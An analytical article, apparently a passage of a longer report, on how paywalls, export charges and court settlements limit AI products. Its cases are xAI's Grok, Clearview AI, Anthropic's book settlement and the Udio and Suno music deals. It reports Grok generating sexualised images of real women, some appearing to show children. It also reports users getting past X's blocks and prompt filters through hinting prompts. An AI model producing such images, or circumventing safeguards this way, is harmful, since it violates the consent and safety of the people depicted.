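A court may never rule on the arrangement. Nvidia and AMD have little reason to sue, because if they won, the government could refuse the licences. Dong, who works for a legal advocacy group, thinks competitors, cloud companies and American chip buyers could bring a case. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in January 2026, but they asked for company records, not an end to the arrangement.

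The charge would face another objection even if it were legal. The Progressive Policy Institute argues that national security analysis alone should determine which chips are sold, and that revenue distorts that analysis. Under the 25% terms, the Treasury earns more with each additional chip officials approve. The charge could in principle reduce sales, but Dong thinks Chinese buyers would almost certainly pay an extra 15% or 25% to get the chips.

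### The paywall on Grok

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into X. Around the end of 2025, users began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not examine the requests behind the images, so its estimate does not show how many were made by altering a real person's photograph without consent.

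On January 9, 2026, Grok began telling users who asked for an image in a reply on X that only paying subscribers could have one. But people without a subscription could still alter photographs with an editing button on X, or through Grok's separate app and website.

X argued that the paywall would help hold people accountable if they used Grok to break the law or X's rules. The argument has some merit, because a subscriber has usually given a payment card, which the police can trace more easily than a throwaway account, and some people who would post an abusive image anonymously would not do it under their own name. But a traceable card deters only those who expect someone to trace it. The woman in the picture would also have to find out about the image and complain before anyone traced the card, and by then strangers would have seen it.

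The British prime minister's office replied that X had turned creating unlawful images into a "premium service". A European Commission spokesman said the Commission did not want to see such images, whether or not the user had paid. These objections are hard to answer as long as subscribers can get the same images that X refuses to everyone else.

The paywall seems to have reduced image generation on X. The New York Times reported that the number of images from Grok's account there fell significantly afterwards. That count includes all kinds of images and excludes the separate app, so it doesn't measure how far sexualised images of real people declined or how many users moved to the app. It also doesn't separate the effect of accountability from the effect of charging for a product that had been free.

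Within a week, on January 14, X said it had also blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This restriction applied to all users, including subscribers. X said it would also block the generation of such images where they were illegal. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards still obtained sexualised pictures in many cases, even after telling it that the person had not consented.

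Governments meanwhile turned to bans. Britain said it would criminalise supplying tools designed to create intimate images without consent, and would bring into force an offence of creating such images. The ban on tools fits a single-purpose "nudification" app better than a general image generator such as Grok, which has many lawful uses. The European Parliament backed adding systems that make such images to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. Its version exempted systems with effective safeguards against such use, so a company like xAI could keep its image generator if its safeguards worked.

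### What each would have needed

One way to find the boundary in these arrangements is to look at the terms other than payment. The August 2025 chip deal has no published terms besides the 15%. Apart from the subscription fee, X's first change provides only a record of who made the image. The January 2026 chip rule would keep all its security conditions even if a court struck down the tariff.

To enforce those conditions, the government would need evidence gathered after delivery. It could require inspections of Chinese data centres or some means of locating the chips, and cut off buyers that broke the terms. Senators have proposed that the Commerce Department track AI chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Beijing might well refuse inspections, and cutting off a buyer would not recover the chips it already had. The limit on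 volume would also be more credible if the government earned nothing from raising it.

X had a much easier task because Grok runs on its developer's own computers. The company could refuse a request before any image existed, and it needed no foreign government's cooperation. For the paywall to count as a boundary, X would have had to close the free routes, verify who its subscribers were and act against those who made abusive images. Even then, the paywall would have worked mainly through the threat of punishment. The block X announced on January 14 was a boundary in the full sense, since no subscriber could pay to get past it, but the Reuters tests suggest its containment rate was low.

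## What a court settlement can bind: Google Books, Clearview AI and the authors' case against Anthropic

X chose its own limits for Grok and could loosen them as far as regulators allow. A company that settles a lawsuit has less freedom because the other side can enforce the terms. A settlement is a contract in which the plaintiffs give up legal claims, in a part called the release, and the defendant pays them, makes promises about its conduct, or both. Like other contracts, it binds only those who agree to it, and if the defendant breaks a promise, the plaintiffs may have to sue again.

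To avoid that, the parties can ask a judge to put the terms into a consent order, which the ACLU's *Joint Motion for Entry of Consent Order and Dismissal* describes as "a court's recording of an agreement". The judge does not decide who was right, but a defendant that breaks the order risks punishment for contempt of court.

Class actions are an exception to the rule that a settlement binds only those who agree. A few named plaintiffs sue for a large group, and the settlement binds every member who doesn't opt out, including people who never heard of the case. So a federal judge must find the terms "fair, reasonable, and adequate" before approving them. Under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the judge must consider whether the lawyers and named plaintiffs represented the class properly, whether the two sides bargained at arm's length, whether the relief is adequate given the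 risks of a trial, and whether the deal treats members equitably.

These tests protect only class members. In the authors' case against Anthropic, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) struck out objections from people outside the class because they had no standing. A judge can approve a settlement that is fair to every member but does nothing about harm to third parties.

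### Google Books

In 2004 Google announced that it would scan the collections of several research libraries. By 2011 it had scanned more than 12 million books, millions of them still in copyright, without asking the rights holders. The public could search the text and read short excerpts. Authors and publishers sued in 2005.

The settlement they negotiated covered much more than snippets. Google could sell online access to whole books, subscriptions to the full database, and advertising beside the pages, and would pass on 63% of the revenue to the copyright owners. It needed the owner's permission to display an in-print book, but could display an out-of-print book until the owner objected. Google would also pay at least $45 million for the books it had already scanned, with at least $60 for each main work.

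Judge Denny Chin rejected the Google Books settlement in March 2011. In *The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc* (Chin, 2011), he had few objections to the payments for past copying. But he held that the rest of the deal, which would have set up a new business and released Google from liability for future acts, exceeded what a court may approve under Rule 23. Laboratorium's *Inside Judge Chin's Opinion* (2011) notes that the legal analysis behind this holding takes up only about five of the opinion's 48 pages.

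One problem was that the deal covered whole books, while the lawsuit was about snippets. A class settlement can release claims that nobody raised in court, but only if they arise from the same facts as the claims in the lawsuit. Google's lawyer acknowledged that the company would not have tried to defend selling entire books. Chin also thought that Congress should decide who controls books whose copyright owners nobody can find.

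A further problem was that the parties had little reason to look for missing copyright owners, because each one who stayed missing left Google another book to sell. Class members who did nothing would have granted Google a licence, whereas in most class actions they would lose a claim for past damage. One woman wrote to the court about her grandfather, who had published his own memoir in 1988 and left the copyright to three daughters. Her family knew who owned the book, but Google would probably have failed to trace the owners and treated it as ownerless.

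Chin did not object to every term about the future. He distinguished the Google settlement from an earlier Supreme Court case, in which a consent decree governed an employer's future conduct to remedy past discrimination. A defendant can therefore agree to limits on what it does next. Permission is harder to arrange because the named plaintiffs could not grant it for authors who had said nothing. Chin urged the parties to negotiate a new deal covering only owners who opted in. Universal could give Udio permission because it controlled the rights it was licensing.

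Other courts may be more lenient. Chin cited a 2002 decision in which the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld a class settlement that created a new business. The Seventh Circuit later considered a case involving Clearview AI, whose database held photographs of much of the public.

### The ACLU's order against Clearview

Clearview AI copies photographs from public websites and uses AI to turn each face into a set of measurements called a facial vector. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets other photographs of that person, with links to the pages where they appeared. The results can reveal someone's name, friends, politics or religion. Clearview's early customers included private companies. In May 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and five other groups sued under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires private companies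 to get consent before collecting face data.

The ACLU and Clearview settled two years later. Under the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release*, Clearview may not give private companies or individuals access to its database anywhere in the United States, whether or not they pay. This ban has no end date, but it allows access that complies with the Illinois statute or falls under one of its exemptions, such as the one for financial institutions. Clearview also agreed to refuse access to state and local police and private buyers in Illinois for five years. It would filter out photographs tagged as coming from Illinois for the same period, and let residents opt out of searches. The deal cost Clearview $250,000 in legal fees and $50,000 for advertisements about the opt-out.

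Clearview had already committed in 2021 to limiting the product to law enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview settles biometric data privacy lawsuit with ACLU*. Its lawyer called the settlement a "huge win" and said the company would make "no changes to its current business model". The ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies* described the same agreement as proof that strong privacy laws work. Both accounts have some merit. Most of the settlement's limits matched ones Clearview had already set for itself, but a company can drop its own policy as soon as private customers look profitable, whereas Clearview would need a change in the law to escape the order.

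Some practices did change. Gizmodo's *ACLU settlement limits Clearview AI's facial recognition* reported that Clearview would have to stop offering police officers free trials without their departments' knowledge. The ban on serving Illinois police went further than the statute. Don Zoufal, a legal adviser to the state's police chiefs, explained in ASIS's *Settlement Would Restrict Database Sales, But Not Impact Clearview AI's Overall Business* that the statute exempts government bodies, so the ACLU could not have won this ban by suing them. Instead, Clearview agreed to give up customers that the law allowed it to have.

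The promise to delete data achieved much less, because Clearview could replace everything it deleted. The company agreed to erase the facial vectors that dated from before it stopped serving private customers. In the same paragraph, the plaintiffs acknowledged that Clearview would recreate them, or already had, under one of the statute's exemptions.

Police outside Illinois could keep using Clearview. Gizmodo reported that the company had about 2,000 publicly funded American agencies as clients, many of them local police forces. Federal agencies may use the database even inside Illinois. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) found that the Bureau of Indian Affairs was using Clearview months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person cases. *Clearview stories* (Cushing and Masnick) reports that Immigration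 and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations, has also spent money on Clearview.

Illinois police may have other sources of face recognition too. The Department of Homeland Security has planned to give local police a face-recognition app that federal immigration agents use, according to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026). The ACLU's order binds Clearview, so it would not stop an Illinois officer from using another supplier's tool.

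Under the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022), only the parties can enforce the settlement. If Clearview secretly sold searches to a shop, a customer whose face turned up could complain to the ACLU or bring a separate case, but could not ask the court to enforce the order. The judge signed it on May 11, 2022, so the five-year ban on Illinois police access ends in May 2027. The plaintiffs also promised not to sue over the same business practices in future, as long as Clearview complies. After the ban ends, they may ask to be released from that promise over Illinois police access only if a new law restricts such access. The promise releases future claims, but the groups that made it signed the contract themselves.

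### A 23% stake in Clearview

Other people also sued Clearview, and their cases became a class action for everyone in the United States whose face was in its database. The Illinois statute allows damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. Clearview could not have paid such sums to a large class, so, like the companies in Shavell's model, it could do more damage than it could pay for. Wayne Andersen, the retired judge who mediated, said it could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars.

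The first round of talks failed for this reason. In the second, the lawyers agreed to take a share of the company. If Clearview went public or was sold, the class would receive the equivalent of a 23% stake. A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the stake or demand cash equal to 17% of Clearview's revenue since the deal's approval. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman approved the settlement in March 2025 and valued the stake at $51.75 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Clearview AI Gets Settlement Approved in Face-Scan Privacy Case* (2025). That figure was based on a $225 million valuation from the year before.

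The class settlement was worth, on paper, more than 170 times what Clearview paid under the ACLU settlement, but it put no new limits on Clearview's business. *Moving ahead*, a summary by the law firm Constangy, lists the settlement master's powers, which included inspecting the company's books, interviewing its managers twice a year and getting details of share sales. These powers would have helped the master judge what the stake was worth, but would not have restricted searches of the database.

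Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia opposed the deal in the trial court. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reported that a coalition of states argued on appeal that people across the country should at least be able to opt out if there was to be no order against Clearview. Two class members who appealed also objected to the form of the payment, because the class would earn more if Clearview sold more searches of class members' faces. They quoted a law review comment by Margaret Schaack that criticised such settlements for "transforming victims into shareholders".

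If Clearview's value had doubled, the class's stake would have doubled too, to $103.5 million. An ordinary class member's share would still have been too small to give them much reason to support face search, but the class's lawyers had more to gain, and they would be paid only when the class was. Andersen recalled that the size of the stake had been especially contentious, because too large a share might have put off the investors Clearview needed "to survive and to thrive". The lawyers for people who objected to Clearview's business therefore had a reason to keep it attractive to investors.

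Supporters of the deal could reply that the alternative was probably bankruptcy, with little or nothing for the class. Some of the original plaintiffs' lawyers seem to have accepted that risk. Their proposals were to continue until Clearview went bankrupt, to settle for restrictions on its conduct alone, or to pursue its customers. None of the eight original class representatives agreed to the equity deal, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four people who did. Bankruptcy might have closed the service, but a buyer might also have acquired the database cheaply. Closing the service would also have ended searches that, as Coleman noted, had helped to solve crimes and clear people who had been wrongly accused.

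On July 13, 2026, the Seventh Circuit overturned the approval. The deal gave ten shares to each class member in Illinois, five to each in California, New York and Virginia, and one to everyone else. Nobody had separately represented the people who would get one share. Hamilton (2026), writing for the court in *In re Clearview AI*, found nothing inherently wrong with the equity stake or the lack of limits on Clearview's conduct. He reasoned that the ACLU's order had already weakened the class's best claims for such limits, and that the objectors had identified no statute that Clearview was clearly violating. The partial limits set in 2022 had thus made it easier for a court to accept a later settlement without any.

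The case is back in the trial court, where the parties may negotiate again. A new deal could divide the money more fairly and still leave the database unchanged. State laws have had more effect on how Clearview operates. Hamilton noted that when states such as California and Virginia passed new privacy laws, the company extended its opt-out or, where it had to, stopped doing business in the state.

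### The authors' case against Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, downloaded millions of books from two pirate collections, LibGen and PiLiMi. Three authors, led by the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued the company. In June 2025 a judge ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled that summer for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval on July 20, 2026.

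The settlement covers 482,460 books. For each book, the copyright owners share about $3,000 before costs and fees, four times the usual $750 minimum for statutory damages, which copyright law sets without requiring proof of loss. By April, owners had claimed 91.3% of the books, while valid opt-outs covered only 1,802. The class's lawyers first asked for $300 million, then reduced their request to $187.5 million, and the court allowed roughly $101.5 million, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*.

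Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reported several appeals against the approval. In November, the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement site nevertheless said that it expected to send the first payments in the week of November 23. These would cover about 70% of the award for each book, with the rest to follow Anthropic's final payment into the fund. That payment of $450 million is due by September 25, 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*.

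In return, the owners released claims about past copying of the listed books, but kept claims about Claude's outputs and about anything Anthropic did on or after August 25, 2025. Owners of unlisted books released no claims. One objector called the release too narrow, but the court said this helped class members because they could still sue over future misconduct. The settlement gave Anthropic no permission for future conduct, so it avoided the problem that led a court to reject the Google Books deal.

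Anthropic must destroy the files it took from the pirate collections, along with copies of them. *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors' Class Action Lawsuit* notes that this requirement does not cover scanned copies. Anthropic also stated in the agreement that it had not trained any commercially released model on any part of either collection. If that is correct, destroying the files could not have changed what Claude can do. Objectors asked the court to order more, including the deletion of models, credit for sources in Claude's answers, and an end to training on scanned books. The court ruled that these requests went beyond the settlement. It can still enforce the terms if either side asks, but the terms don't limit how Anthropic trains its next model on books it has acquired lawfully.

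### Large payments as a deterrent

Defenders of settlements like this one can argue that the sum itself will change behaviour, because other developers will know about it when they decide where to get their books. Susman Godfrey's *Court Grants Final Approval of Historic $1.5 Billion AI Copyright Settlement*, a statement by one of the authors' law firms, calls the settlement the largest known copyright recovery in history.

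The argument is persuasive in the case of piracy. At an assumed $30 a copy, all the books on the list would have cost about $14.5 million, plus scanning. A developer that expected to pay $1.5 billion if caught would save money by buying the books, even if it thought the chance of being caught was only 2%. However, pirated files are available at once, and a company in a race may value the months it saves at more than $14.5 million. Still, few lawyers would now advise a client to download a pirate library.

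But a developer that buys and scans the same books can train much the same model. An author who fears competition from machine-written novels then gains a sale or two but no say over the training. The payment deters developers from acquiring books in the way the court had found unlawful, but not from training on books.

The size of the threat also depends on the law behind it. Copyright owners could seek damages of at least $750 per registered work, and the class excluded books without a timely registration. Most people in the Clearview class had no comparable claim. Those outside the four favoured states relied mainly on unjust enrichment, the principle that nobody should keep a gain made at another's expense, and Hamilton called their claim speculative. Where no statute sets damages for a harm, the payment will rarely be large enough to deter anyone.

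The Clearview deal would also have done little to discourage a founder with little money. The existing owners would have kept 77% of a company that the lawsuit accused of building its product unlawfully, so someone planning a similar start-up could reasonably expect to keep most of it even after being caught.

A settlement also leaves the law unsettled for other developers. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that the case ended without the precedent that the rest of the industry dreads. Another company can still hope for a more favorable ruling or a smaller settlement. Anthropic still faces legal risk, because the authors can sue it again over outputs or new piracy. The ACLU, by contrast, gave up most of its right to sue Clearview again in exchange for limits on the company's sales.

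## Licensed music generators: the Udio and Suno agreements

Anthropic's settlement with authors dealt only with past copying. The record labels that settled with Udio and Suno also licensed the generators to keep operating within limits. Universal required Udio to keep customers' songs on Udio's own site, while Warner let Suno's customers continue downloading theirs, up to a monthly cap. Because the two services are similar, the deals allow a rough comparison of a strict limit with a loose one.

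### The suits behind the deals

In June 2024, Universal, Sony and Warner sued Udio and Suno over the copying of recordings for training and over some of the songs the generators produced. The Independent's *Universal Music and AI song tool Udio settle lawsuit* gives an example from the Udio case. The prompt "my tempting 1964 girl smokey sing hitsville soul pop", which hints at the Temptations' "My Girl" without naming the group or the song, produced a song that, according to the lawsuit, had the same chords as the original and a very similar melody.

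In September 2025 the labels added a claim that Udio had illegally taken training material from YouTube. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform*, Udio replied that American law forbids breaking controls on access to a work, but not controls on copying something anyone can already play. The new claim gave the labels a second way to win because, as in the authors' case, a court might accept the training and still object to how the company got its material.

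### What Universal got from Udio

Universal and Udio announced their settlement on October 29, 2025, and Udio immediately stopped downloads. Customers could no longer put their songs on streaming services or use them in personal content, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025). Subscribers had paid for a service that included downloads and had no part in the negotiation, and many wrote on Reddit that they would cancel. "We know the pain it causes to you," Udio replied in a post quoted by the San Mateo Daily Journal. FBC News' *AI song generator Udio offers brief window for downloads* (2025) reported that Udio then gave customers 48 hours, starting Monday, November 3, to download their songs. This was fairer to people who had already paid, but it also released files that neither company can recall.

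Most of the other terms concern a new service. Universal Music Group promised that Udio would launch a subscription platform in 2026 where people could customise, stream and share music, using a model trained on authorised and licensed recordings. Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, said that customers would be able to remix favourite songs and that artists could choose which uses of their music to permit. If Udio leaves out the recordings of artists who refuse, those artists will be better protected than they would be by a filter, because a model is unlikely to reproduce a recording it wasn't trained on.

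Permission is harder to define when a song has several contributors. The Music Artists Coalition, an artists' group associated with the manager Irving Azoff, asked what would happen if a track's writers or performers disagreed, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s Udio deal prompts questions from Irving Azoff*. If each song had four contributors who each independently agreed 80% of the time, requiring unanimous consent would make only 41% of songs available (0.8⁴). Requiring only a majority would allow some musicians' work into the model against their wishes.

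Warner settled with Udio three weeks after Universal did. Its agreement also covers recordings and songwriting rights and provides for models trained on licensed music, according to Bloomberg Law's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025). *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio* (Moon, 2026) reported that Sony was still the only major label without a Udio deal when it sued the company again in July 2026. The new suit covers thousands of recordings that the court had refused to let Sony add to its first case, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*. Although Udio gave up downloads, it still faces the threat of litigation that had persuaded it to settle.

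In September 2026, ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026) still described the licensed platform as one that Universal and Udio were developing. More than ten months after the deal, its main visible effect had been to restrict Udio's existing product.

In July, the copy-protection company BuyDRM announced that Udio had adopted its software, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026). This software encrypts a stream so that only an approved player can decode it. Anyone can still record the sound as it plays, but copying a three-minute song then takes three minutes. Copying 10,000 songs would take 500 hours, or about three weeks of continuous playback, though someone could run several players at once. The protection therefore slows down bulk uploaders but hardly hinders a person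 who wants one song for a birthday video.

### How fingerprinting works, and what it misses

Universal and Udio also announced fingerprinting and filtering. Audio fingerprinting is the technique behind Shazam, the phone app that identifies songs as they play. The software measures how strong each pitch is at each moment of a recording and keeps only the strongest points, because those survive background noise and file compression. It then pairs each point with a few that come shortly afterwards and turns each pair into a code made up of the two pitches and the time between them. A song yields thousands of codes, and the software stores each one with the song's name and when it occurs in the song.

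To identify an unknown clip, the software works out its codes the same way and looks them up. Some codes match by accident, but at unrelated moments. If codes at seconds 5, 6 and 9 of the clip match codes at seconds 65, 66 and 69 of one song, the difference is 60 seconds every time. With enough matches like these, the clip almost certainly comes from that recording.

The company running a generator can use fingerprinting to stop customers from uploading a label's recordings as raw material, and to catch outputs that reproduce one. It can also fingerprint its own outputs so that streaming services can recognise any that leave its platform. But fingerprinting matches particular recordings, and a generated song is usually a new recording. The sounds in the imitation of "My Girl", and their timing, would have differed from those in the Temptations' record, so few of its codes would match, however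 close the melody. Programs that compare melodies can find some of these songs, but they also raise false alarms because many unrelated songs share chords and short phrases. Recognising a singer's voice requires a different kind of detector.

Fingerprinting can also miss real copies. Playing a track 10% faster raises every pitch and shortens every gap, so simple codes no longer match, although newer systems allow for this. In September 2026, Universal sued DistroKid, a company that delivers independent musicians' songs to streaming services, alleging among other things that it kept distributing sped-up and slowed-down versions of Universal's recordings. DistroKid calls the claim that it lacks adequate filtering "flat-out wrong" (Boles, 2026, *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit*).

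Prompt filters can block an artist's name but may miss a hint such as "smokey sing hitsville". Suno says it refuses to compose a song from an artist's name. Elvis Presley's rights holders and Eminem's publisher have nevertheless sued it, alleging that its songs imitate Presley's voice and copy Eminem's lyrics (Loupia, 2026, *Suno fait l'objet de deux nouvelles plaintes*).

### Suno keeps its downloads

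Warner settled with Suno in November 2025, the same month it settled with Udio, but on looser terms. The companies announced that songs made on free accounts would stay on Suno, while subscribers could download a limited number each month and pay for more. Suno has since capped subscribers' monthly downloads, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch* (2026).

A download cap works like a price for anyone willing to buy more. If a $10 subscription allowed 200 downloads a month, most hobbyists would never notice the limit, and someone who wanted 10,000 songs could buy 50 subscriptions for $500, or 5 cents a song. If a streaming service paid $3 per thousand plays, each song would earn back its 5 cents after 17 plays. These figures are illustrative, but at similar prices a cap would probably stop only the least successful bulk uploaders, unless Suno also prevented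 people from opening many accounts.

On September 9, 2026, Suno launched its v6 models, which it developed with Warner, BMG and Believe, which owns the distributor TuneCore. Suno said it would retire all its earlier models the same day. It had agreed to do so in the Warner settlement, according to *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026). Suno could retire the models because they ran on its own service.

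Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, said that the company had trained v6 from scratch on licensed material and user data, with nothing from Universal or Sony. The user data records which of two generated songs a customer preferred. *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports the labels' allegation that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music. Suno's account leaves one possible route, the user data, because any preferences collected before v6 existed were between songs by older models, which had learned from the labels' recordings. But a choice between two songs carries far less information than a recording, so it is unclear how much v6 could have learned this way.

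| | Udio | Suno |
|---|---|---|
| Major labels that have settled | Universal and Warner | Warner |
| Downloads | None since the 48-hour window | Monthly cap for subscribers |
| Training on licensed music | Promised for a new platform | v6, according to Suno |
| Checks | Fingerprinting, filtering, copy protection | Fingerprinting, watermarking, filter on artists' names |

The watermark in the last row is an inaudible signal that Suno adds to each song and that software can detect. It shows where a song came from but not whether it resembles someone else's, and it helps only if the streaming service checks for it.

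### The cases still in court

Universal and Sony are still suing Suno, and the possible damages have grown. Their first case concerns 560 recordings. In September 2026 they filed a second over 60,202 more, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). At the maximum of $150,000 a work, the first case could cost Suno $84 million and the second more than $9 billion. At the $750 minimum, the second would still cost about $45 million.

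Suno admits that it took training audio from YouTube. It argues that this was fair use and that the labels are misusing their copyrights, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). In June, Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) predicted a pivotal ruling that summer, but the court has not yet decided the question. The two sides have until June 22, 2027, to file the motions that could settle it, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Suno has asked the court to pause the second case until that decision.

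The labels argue that "market dilution" should count as harm, meaning that a flood of generated songs can damage the market for recordings even if none of them copies a particular track. To prove it, they need to know where Suno's songs go, but Suno doesn't track songs after customers export them. *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music* (Houghton, 2026) reports that Universal and Sony have therefore asked a court to make DistroKid disclose how many uploads its software flagged as AI-generated and how much those songs earned. Udio avoids this problem because its songs stay on its site, where they are easy to count.

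A German court has moved faster. *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) reports that GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, won a copyright case against Suno in Munich on July 31. In the United States, the publisher Round Hill Music is seeking damages from Suno that it says could approach or exceed $1 billion, and it says it does not intend to settle.

The fair-use ruling will affect what the labels can demand in their next deals. If the court holds that training was lawful, the labels will lose much of the threat that got Udio to accept the walled garden, and Udio will have little reason to renew restrictions that its main rival avoided. If Suno loses, Universal and Sony can ask it for the terms that Udio accepted, or refuse to license it at all.

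### Who gets paid

Universal says its artists will receive money from both the Udio settlement for past copying and the licences for future use, according to Bloomberg Law's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025). The companies did not disclose the amounts. Suno pays its partner labels a share of its revenue, and each label decides how to divide the money among its artists, as ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026) reported.

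A revenue share gives a label conflicting incentives about where to set the boundary. Warner may lose streaming income when Suno's songs compete with its own, but it earns more when Suno attracts more subscribers or sells more downloads. Independent musicians and rival labels bear the rest of the harm from this competition, so Warner may accept a looser cap than they would choose.

Some musicians on the recordings may get nothing. The American Federation of Musicians, a union whose members include session players, has sued Universal and two Warner labels for licensing recordings to AI companies without telling or paying those players. The union's contract requires the labels to give notice and negotiate pay when they put a recording to a "new use", and the union says that training a commercial model is such a use. The labels reply that the clause sets no pay scale for AI, and that the union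 should seek one in contract talks rather than in court. Houghton (2026), in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*, reported in September that the judge was considering the labels' motion to dismiss.

The union also points out that in 2024 the labels said AI models harmed human creators, but now say those creators are owed nothing from the licences. The labels' legal argument may still be right, since promising to negotiate doesn't commit them to paying a particular sum. A win for the union would redistribute the money without changing the limits on the music generators. But if the case goes ahead, the labels may have to disclose their licences and the recordings they handed over, and outsiders could then check what Udio and Suno agreed to.

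Much of the money paid for existing recordings is probably economic rent, because a song from 1964 exists whether or not anyone pays for it now. The prospect of licence income might persuade labels and musicians to record more in future, but only if enough of it reaches them. In a related accusation, DistroKid says Universal sued "to hobble" a competitor, while Suno accuses the labels of extending an unlawful monopoly. Both companies have an obvious interest in making these claims. Universal says its suit against DistroKid is not about clearly labelled AI music.

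In September 2026, Universal Music Group (2026) announced another licensing agreement, with the audio company ElevenLabs, for a platform where fans can remix songs by participating artists. *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform* (Angelo, 2026) describes such licences as a way to turn the targets of lawsuits into paying customers.

### Where the users and the songs went

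The Associated Press described an "apparent exodus" of paying customers from Udio after it stopped downloads, but it relied on Reddit posts, and people who threaten to cancel don't always do it. Those who did leave could switch to Suno, which makes similar songs and still allows downloads. People with a suitable computer could also run open-weight song generators such as YuE and ACE-Step themselves, and no company could stop them from saving the songs.

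Houghton cites an analysis from a LinkedIn post which found that 92.8% of 1,743 AI tracks by 886 artists were made with Suno. This doesn't show that Udio's customers moved to Suno, because Udio's songs are not supposed to leave its site and would be rare among released tracks even if it had kept every customer. The sample may not represent AI music in general, but it suggests that confining Udio's songs to its site leaves most released AI music unaffected.

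Deezer, a French streaming service that uses software to detect AI music, provides better evidence on the total. In November 2025, just after Udio's download window closed, it reported receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. By July 2026, such tracks made up half of all new uploads, according to Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*. 송 (2026), writing for the Korean news site Wikitree, put the number at nearly 90,000 a day in October. The agreements did not stop the flow, though it might have grown even faster if Udio had kept its download button.

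The same Korean report put these songs' share of listening on Deezer at only 1% to 3%. The share may be higher on services that do less to limit them, since Deezer keeps them out of its recommendations. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that it had excluded more than 42 million by October. Listeners can't reliably avoid these songs by ear. In a survey by Deezer (2026), 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but the company's data showed that 57% of people did.

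### Disney's characters in Sora

Film studios face a similar choice, and Disney set a different limit. In December 2025 it agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for Sora, a video generator, but withheld actors' faces and voices. A label can't easily separate a song from its singer the way a studio can separate a cartoon character from its voice actor, because the singer's voice is a large part of the recording the label licenses.

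The arrangement ended too soon to show whether the boundary worked. In March 2026 OpenAI announced it was closing Sora, and Disney dropped a planned $1 billion investment in the company. Disney's limits applied only to one developer's product, so they had no effect once people turned to other video generators.

### Imitation and competition

In their complaints, the labels alleged two harms. One is imitation, where a generated song resembles a particular recording or singer. The other is market substitution, where people use generated songs instead of recorded ones, whether or not they resemble an existing recording or singer.

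The agreements deal best with close copies. Fingerprinting can catch a reproduced recording, and leaving a catalogue out of the training data makes reproduction less likely. The agreements do much less to prevent resemblance to a person. The songwriters Jason Isbell and David Lowery have sued Suno for exploiting artists' names and likenesses, and 16 more plaintiffs, including the Chicks, joined them in November 2026. The plaintiffs argue that a label's licence for a recording does not cover the artist's identity, and that Suno's v6 still accepts their names as prompts. "Franz Nicolay" allegedly produced accordion-led folk-punk, and "Willie Colón" allegedly produced trombone salsa with his name in the lyrics, including the accent.

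Suno says its current models turn an artist's name into a general description of musical characteristics. That could explain the accordion and the trombone, but not the name in the lyrics. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reports that the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss because the artists had filed a new complaint. The denial therefore does not show which side is right. If the artists win, they will have their own veto, and companies that make music generators will have to bargain with them as well as with their labels.

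The difference between Udio and Suno matters most for market substitution. Many streaming services pay musicians from a shared pot, divided by share of plays. If the pot is $100 million and generated songs get 2% of the plays, $2 million less goes to everyone else. Udio's songs can't earn a share of that pot unless someone copies them off the platform illicitly, and its customers can't use them in videos in place of licensed music. Suno's songs can be used in both ways, so Warner's cap slows substitution at best.

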